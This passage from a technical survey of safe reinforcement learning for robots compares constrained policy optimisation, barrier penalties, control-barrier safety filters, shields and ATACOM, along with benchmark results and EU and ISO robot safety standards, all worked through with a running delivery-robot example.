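CPO can also get stuck, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO* with a two-decision problem. Suppose the delivery robot must never hit anyone, and the best route runs through a corridor where it hasn't yet learned to steer around people. It could reduce collisions by learning to steer around them or by entering the corridor less often. As long as the robot sometimes hits people there, CPO will never make it more likely to enter. In the two-decision problem, the final policy is perfectly safe but can earn much less reward than the best safe policy.

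The paper's method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction, normally 75%, of the largest possible reduction in cost. This leaves room for the update to increase reward too, so training still encourages the robot to enter the corridor while it learns to steer.

### Penalties that start before the limit

Projection-based CPO, which *GUARD* (2023) describes, first updates the policy for reward alone and then moves it back to the nearest policy that meets the limit. Yang and colleagues instead add a barrier, a penalty that grows as the remaining margin shrinks. The penalty's slope doubles each time the margin halves, so the push away from the limit gets stronger before the robot breaks the limit.

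Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reward the robot for keeping its cost below the limit. Their method, IP3O, calculates the excess x, which is the predicted cost minus the limit, and subtracts η times

x, if x is zero or more

α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

When the robot is under the limit, the second expression is negative, so subtracting it increases the robot's score. This bonus levels off when the robot is far below the limit, so that the robot doesn't give up its task to collect more of it.

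Hazra and colleagues state that if η is at least as large as the biggest Lagrange multiplier, this method has the same solutions as the original constrained problem. The delivery robot, whose multiplier is about 42, is a counterexample. If η is 50 and α is 0.5, the robot gains at least 49 points for each collision it avoids, even when it is already under the 1% limit. Taking the short route earns it only 42 points per extra collision, so it takes the long route every time. The error is in the part of the proof that deals with policies just under the limit. The result may still be safer, because the robot no longer uses up its whole allowance of collisions to save a few steps.

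### Results on Safety Gym and Safety Gymnasium

Researchers usually compare these methods on Safety Gym, the set of navigation tasks that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used, or on its successor, Safety Gymnasium. In some tasks, the robot must push boxes or press buttons among hazards. Safety Gymnasium also includes walking and swimming robots with speed limits.

In the original Safety Gym results, penalty methods found policies that met the limits and did better than CPO, reversing the ranking from the CPO experiments. *Safe Value Functions* cites these results as evidence for penalties. However, the penalties in that benchmark were Lagrange multipliers, which the algorithm adjusted during training. The results therefore support one way of enforcing a limit over another, but don't show that a fixed penalty works better than a limit.

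Many studies set the cost limit at 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, the robot may spend 25 steps in hazards. Wagner and colleagues argue that such a limit makes no sense when the cost represents a catastrophe, and set the limit to zero. They compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods on seven tasks, training each method five times for 20 million steps. The table shows some results for a task in which a simple robot must reach goals among many hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to standard algorithms, and CUP is another projection method.

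| Method | Average reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% |

In this group, every gain in safety came with a loss of reward. CPO had more episodes without a violation than TRPO-Lagrangian on six of the seven tasks, but its average reward was negative on five. A negative reward means that the robot moved away from its goals more than towards them, so although CPO's robot was fairly safe, it was useless on those five tasks. Which method looks better depends on how much people value a robot that avoids hazards by not doing its task.

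SB-TRPO offered the best compromise on most tasks, but on the harder navigation tasks its robot still broke the rules in about a third of episodes, and no method came close to perfect safety. Wagner and colleagues suggest that training cannot remove every violation because violations are too infrequent and estimates from a finite number of episodes are too noisy. They recommend adding safeguards when the robot is in use.

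A limit of zero is especially difficult for Lagrangian methods because the measured cost can't be negative, so λ can rise but never fall. If λ grows too large early in training, the robot stays too cautious from then on. Wagner and colleagues therefore also tested the earlier methods with a limit of 15. With this higher limit, the robots became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned somewhat more reward but were again less safe.

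Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three sets of tasks, using the usual limit of 25. It had the smallest violations overall on two of them and came slightly behind the best method on the third, Safety Gymnasium. There, they had chosen a smaller bonus for staying under the limit, and the robot earned more reward but often exceeded the limit. IP3O therefore removes the need to choose a penalty, but α still has to be chosen to suit the task.

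### Limits for legged and household robots

Kim and colleagues used limits to train controllers for legged robots, and the controllers also worked on real robots. This is better evidence that limits help engineers build real robots than benchmarks with simple simulated ones, which don't show whether they do. The researchers used two kinds of limit, one on the probability of an unwanted event and one on the average value of a physical quantity. Engineers can often take such limits from a robot's specifications, and can set new ones for a different robot without rebalancing a long list of reward terms. Like the AnyBipe checks, though, these limits mostly govern the robot's own movement and do little to protect bystanders.

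*SafeVLA* (2025) applied a constrained MDP to a vision-language-action model that carries out household tasks in simulation. Compared with the best earlier method, it reduced the total cost of safety violations by about 84% and slightly raised the success rate. Reinforcement learning can therefore make such a model less harmful if the training signal includes the harm. We can't infer from this result how the model treats harms that the researchers left out of the cost.

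### Choosing a limit

Supporters of constraints argue that a limit is easier to state and doesn't need retuning whenever something else changes. When the delivery robot's engineers lowered the discount factor to 0.9, the penalty needed to keep the robot on the long route rose from 42 to about 316. A limit of 1 collision per 100 trips would have meant the same before and after the change, as long as the engineers counted collisions without discounting them. They could also discuss that limit with the people who work in the building, who would struggle to say whether a penalty of 316 was high or low.

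Critics reply that the engineers still need a cost function, and now a threshold too. A poor threshold can be as harmful as a poor penalty. If the engineers allowed collisions on only 0.25% of trips, the delivery robot could meet the limit only by staying at the dock half the time. If it always had to leave the dock, no policy would meet the limit, and a Lagrangian algorithm would keep raising λ indefinitely.

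The harm from setting the limit too high is less visible. Raising it from 0.5% to 1% doubles the number of people the robot hits and saves an average of 0.2 steps per trip. A robot trained under a limit gains nothing by avoiding harm that the limit allows, even if avoiding it would take very few extra steps. With a penalty, it would keep avoiding collisions as long as each one lost it more points than it saved.

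If some risk is unavoidable, engineers have to choose either a penalty for harm or a limit on how much to allow, and each choice implies the other. Lagrangian training lets them check the connection, because λ estimates the penalty that a limit implies. For the delivery robot, λ stays just above 42 when the limit is 1%. If each step takes a second, the engineers have accepted one more collision for every 42 seconds the robot saves, and they may well decide to lower the limit when they see that figure.

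## Blocking unsafe actions before they are carried out

With penalties and cost limits, the delivery robot learns to avoid hitting people only after it has hit some or come close. Its engineers could instead add a component that checks each action the policy chooses and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the motors. The robot could then explore without hurting anyone, which researchers call safe exploration.

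Some methods only make dangerous exploration less likely. In *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026) steer a robot arm's exploration towards safe regions and penalise it for getting close to obstacles. The arm collided less often than it did with the other methods they tested, but they note that their rewards don't formally guarantee safety. Methods that block unsafe actions before the robot carries them out aim to provide that guarantee.

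### How a safety filter works

A safety filter runs at every time step. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes it as a function that takes the robot's state and a proposed action and returns the action the robot will carry out.

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the robot, or a learned estimate, to predict whether the robot could still avoid harm after taking it.
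3. If so, the action goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If not, the filter sends the safe action closest to the proposed one.

Many filters carry out the second step with a control barrier function, h, the measure of safety that Nilaksh and colleagues built into their reward. There, a large enough task reward could outweigh the barrier condition. A filter enforces the condition on h and its rate of change, ḣ, directly:

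ḣ ≥ −αh

The positive constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so h is the distance minus 0.5. The condition limits its speed to α × (distance − 0.5). If α is 1 per second, the robot may drive at 2 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres from the wall and at 1 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away. At 0.5 metres it must stand still. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 1. It doesn't change sideways movement, because that doesn't bring the robot closer to the wall.

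This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed as sharply as the filter demands. At 2 metres per second, it would have to slow down at 2 metres per second squared, and a robot with weaker brakes would overshoot. Engineers can allow for this by subtracting the stopping distance from the margin:

h = distance − 0.5 − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking. The barrier condition now limits acceleration to b × (αh/v − 1). The table shows the result for a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with b and α both equal to 1.

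| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2 | 1 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −0.5 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

A robot that brakes fully from 1 metre away stops exactly 0.5 metres from the wall. If it were still moving at the same speed at 0.9 metres, no action could keep it from crossing the limit. In this example, the states where h is at least zero therefore form the viability kernel.

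A filter also has to run often enough. With the simpler speed limit, a robot 1.5 metres from the wall is allowed to drive at 1 metre per second. If the filter ran only every 2 seconds, the robot would hit the wall before the next check. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that the error from applying the continuous condition step by step approaches zero as the steps get shorter. Typical simulators use steps of 0.01 seconds or less.

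### Shields for a robot that chooses from a list

The delivery robot picks from a few separate moves, so there may be no safe move close to the one it proposes. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) distinguishes three ways of altering a policy's actions. Projection finds the nearest safe action, as in the wall example. Replacement substitutes some other safe action. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Researchers often call such a filter a shield. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff) describes earlier work in which masking prevented all collisions in simulated motorway driving and sped up learning.

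Suppose a perfect shield makes the delivery robot wait on every trip where it would otherwise hit somebody. Nobody gets hurt on either route, even with the goal-only reward. Each collision becomes a delay, which that reward already penalises. The robot still takes the short route unless each wait lasts more than about 42 steps, the same threshold as for a collision penalty, but there is no longer a reason to object to that route.

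### Restricting the robot to safe directions

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", converts every output of the policy into a safe movement, so no further correction is needed. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by some of ATACOM's developers, compares this to a point that stays on a sphere by moving along its surface.

To turn the limit at the wall into a surface, ATACOM adds an extra variable μ and requires that

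distance − 0.5 = μ²/2

The pairs of distance and μ that satisfy this equation form a curve, and the robot may only move along it. When the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall, each unit of movement along the curve changes its distance by 0.89 units. This falls to 0.41 units at 0.6 metres and 0 at 0.5 metres. However large a movement the policy outputs, less of it goes towards the wall as the robot gets closer.

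The squared variable causes a problem because μ = 2 and μ = −2 describe the same distance, so the same output from the policy can move the robot towards the wall or away from it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, explain that this can make training fail, since the policy doesn't observe μ. Their version gives each distance a single value of μ and barely changes the robot's movements when it is far from a limit. It also works for wheeled robots that can't move sideways, and for moving obstacles whose speed is known or can be estimated. They demonstrated it on a real robot that carried a cup of water past a person looking at a phone.

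The Robohub article describes two limitations of ATACOM. First, a digital controller moves in small straight steps, which drift off the surface. A correction term pulls the robot back, but tiny violations remain. Second, the protection covers each step but not the whole journey. A delivery robot could avoid each person and still get boxed in by a crowd, just as a prey animal can avoid each predator and still be trapped by the group.

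### Limits on speed and force

A robot that hands tools to people will sometimes touch them, so engineers may limit the force of contact instead of preventing all contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contact that clamps part of the body from contact that leaves the person free to move away. Experiments suggest that people can safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher when they are free to move than when they are clamped.

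An arm that stops only after it detects contact stops too late to reduce the first spike in force much, so it has to slow down beforehand. A 2024 draft from the international standards body ISO included a reduced-speed mode that treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. But the energy of an impact also depends on the moving mass. At that speed, a 4-kilogram mass has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy and a 40-kilogram mass has 1.25 joules. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits in this mode, and that the mode allows only blunt surfaces.

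The system SARA shield predicts whether a robot arm could touch a person and whether it could clamp them. It then slows the arm until its energy is below the limit for that type of contact and part of the body. The arm can move faster than it could if engineers had to treat every possible contact as clamping. The limits apply whatever the policy has learned, so they reduce harm even if its reward was badly chosen.

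### Learning next to a person

Thumm and Althoff tested a shield on a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a desk where a person was working. The policy picked a new target for the joints every 0.2 seconds, and the shield checked the movement 250 times a second.

At each check, the shield plans a short stretch of the intended movement followed by an emergency stop. It calculates all the space the arm could sweep through before coming to rest, and all the space the person could reach in that time if no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm carries out the next stretch. If they do, it carries out the emergency stop verified at an earlier check. An arm that starts at rest therefore always has a safe way to stop. With the settings in the study, stopping from full speed takes about 0.23 seconds, in which a hand could move about 45 centimetres.

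In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. It hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the shield, but with the shield the arm never hit the person while moving. Both versions reached the target in about 65% of episodes by the end of training, although the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. Giving the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions didn't improve its training.

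About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

In the second experiment, the person stood on the direct path to the target. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes after that, and it never learned to reach the target reliably. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the shield gave the arm more time to practise and made it better at the task as well as safer.

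These are strong results for a shield, but they come only from simulation, using one recording of a person's movements started at different times and places. The shield also guarantees only that the robot has stopped before anyone touches it, and this narrow requirement is what makes useful work possible.

### When the learner never experiences the danger

A filter can keep the policy from learning which actions are unsafe. At 1.5 metres from the wall, the robot drives at 1 metre per second whether the policy proposes 1, 1.5 or 5 metres per second, so all three proposals earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favour the safe proposal, just as the goal-only reward did not discourage collisions. The policy may come to depend on the filter.

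Filtering out unsafe actions needn't limit performance if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without regard to safety, while a filter keeps it inside the safe set, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. But adding a filter only after training can reduce performance. *FAITH* (2026) reports that its policy received less reward when it wasn't trained through the filter, because it hadn't adapted to the corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

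Models that learn by imitation have a related problem. *Intervention-Robust VLA* points out that a correction can take the robot into situations that its human demonstrators never showed it, and proposes a more varied set of demonstrations as a remedy.

Engineers can also reduce the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In a navigation task, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found that a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions above all else and perform much worse.

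Checking the whole of a proposed action in advance worked better. If the action would probably trigger an emergency stop, the system replaces it with a random verified action or moves its target to a nearby safe point. On a robot arm working near a simulated person, this reduced emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement didn't reduce performance on this task, but it was less effective in Safety Gym, where the system often couldn't find a safe replacement. A Lagrangian method that penalised interventions failed to learn a good policy for the arm, even after extensive tuning.

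### Training with a filter and running without one

Running a filter on a humanoid is difficult, because the robot has little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of its own position. In CBF-RL, the filter therefore operates only during training, in simulation. The researchers also add a barrier term to the reward:

(ḣ + αh, if negative) + exp(−(proposed speed − corrected speed)²/σ²) − 1

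The first part of the penalty applies to proposals that break the barrier condition, and the second increases with the size of the correction. If the robot proposes 1.5 metres per second where the limit is 1, and σ is 0.5, the two parts are −0.5 and −0.63. A safe proposal incurs no penalty. During training, the robot never carries out the dangerous action but still loses points for proposing it.

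Yang, Werner and colleagues compared versions of the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with obstacles. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

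The policy trained with only a filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no protection, which is clear evidence of dependence on the filter. The barrier reward largely prevented this dependence, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%. These figures are a good reason to keep the filter on if a robot can run one.

The results also suggest that most of the lasting benefit came from the reward. In tests without a filter, the full method beat the barrier reward alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened to about 4 points. The training filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and far fewer collisions during training.

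However, the version with neither protection was a weak baseline. It lost 1 point for hitting an obstacle, while a single step at full speed towards the goal earned 20. The barrier term had a weight of 100. The study didn't test a larger collision penalty, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the form of the barrier term and how much from its size.

The researchers then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without a filter. One barrier measured its distance from the nearest obstacle, and another measured the distance between its swinging foot and the next stair. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its speed command would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a robot trained without the barrier caught its foot and stumbled. These demonstrations show that the learned behaviour can carry over to a real machine, but the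 study doesn't report how often they succeeded.

### Learned safety filters

Engineers can calculate the stopping distance of a wheeled robot, but working out which states are safe for a walking or soft-bodied robot is much harder. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, learn this from experience. They train a second policy whose only task is to stay safe. It earns up to 1 point per step, with more points for staying farther from danger. If it enters an unsafe state at step t, it receives

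−1/(γᵗ(1 − γ))

This formula offsets the discounting that, in *Safe Value Functions*, weakened a penalty that arrived long after the mistake. With γ = 0.99, the penalty grows from 100 at the start of an episode to about 273 at step 100. States from which the robot can stay safe have positive values. A car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour one metre from the kerb has a negative value, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

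The filter accepts an action if its learned value is above a threshold, which in theory is zero, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest value. The guarantee holds only if the learned values are exact, which they rarely are, so the researchers raise the threshold to make the filter more cautious. In a simulated driving task, a threshold of about 67, which they had to find by search, gave the highest return of any method with no violations.

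A learned filter also needs experience of danger. In this method, training episodes end when the robot enters an unsafe state, so the filter learns from failures much as a penalised policy does. Sue and colleagues learned the values in simulation for their test on a real soft robotic limb.

### Missed hazards and excessive caution

A filter can only protect people it has information about. In the Safety Gym experiments by Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, the shield received the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had only distance readings. The researchers gave the shield these positions because some obstacles hid others, and a shield that had to allow for hidden obstacles would have been more restrictive. The delivery robot's engineers have a similar choice to make about corners. If they assume that nobody is around a corner, the robot may hit someone, but if they assume that somebody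 might be, it has to slow down at every corner.

Worst-case assumptions about people can also make a robot very slow. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1 second and 0.5 metres to stop, and in that second a person could come 2 metres closer. The robot would have to stay 2.5 metres away from everyone, which is impossible in most corridors. At 0.25 metres per second, it would have to stay only about 0.53 metres away, so the filter would let it pass people, but at a quarter of its normal speed, even though hardly anyone suddenly rushes at a delivery robot.

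Filters block only the harms that engineers specify. One of the Safety Gym tasks also counted pressing the wrong button as a cost. The researchers left this rule out of the shield because a button could change from right to wrong at the moment of contact, so even a stationary robot might be breaking the rule. The shielded robots hit no obstacles but continued to press wrong buttons. Adding a Lagrangian cost limit reduced these errors considerably. For many robots, it makes sense to combine a filter for collisions with a cost limit or penalty for lesser harms that are hard to predict.

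### What robot safety standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during the learning phase. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Under these rules, the delivery robot could learn a better route but not learn to raise its own speed limit near people.

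These provisions don't require a separate controller to enforce the limits. The regulation even allows for safety functions that use machine learning, which a European Parliament summary lists among the categories of machinery that a third party must assess.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), a standard for industrial robots, has clauses on monitoring speed, limiting stopping distance and force, and keeping a distance from people. According to its introduction, the safety functions for working alongside people can be part of the robot, a protective device, or both. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the new standards give almost every safety function a default performance level, a measure of how reliably it must work. Designers can use the default or carry out their own detailed risk assessment.

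A separate safety controller therefore doesn't seem to be compulsory in every case, but the safety functions have to meet their own requirements, however well the robot does its job. Manufacturers will probably find it easier to show that a small, fixed filter meets these requirements than to show that a large neural network that also steers the robot does.

The ISO standard covers workplaces that exclude the public, so it wouldn't apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. Many shields also depend on stopping the robot, but a two-legged humanoid may fall over if it loses power, so even an emergency stop has to be a controlled movement. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* addresses machines that need active control to stay upright.
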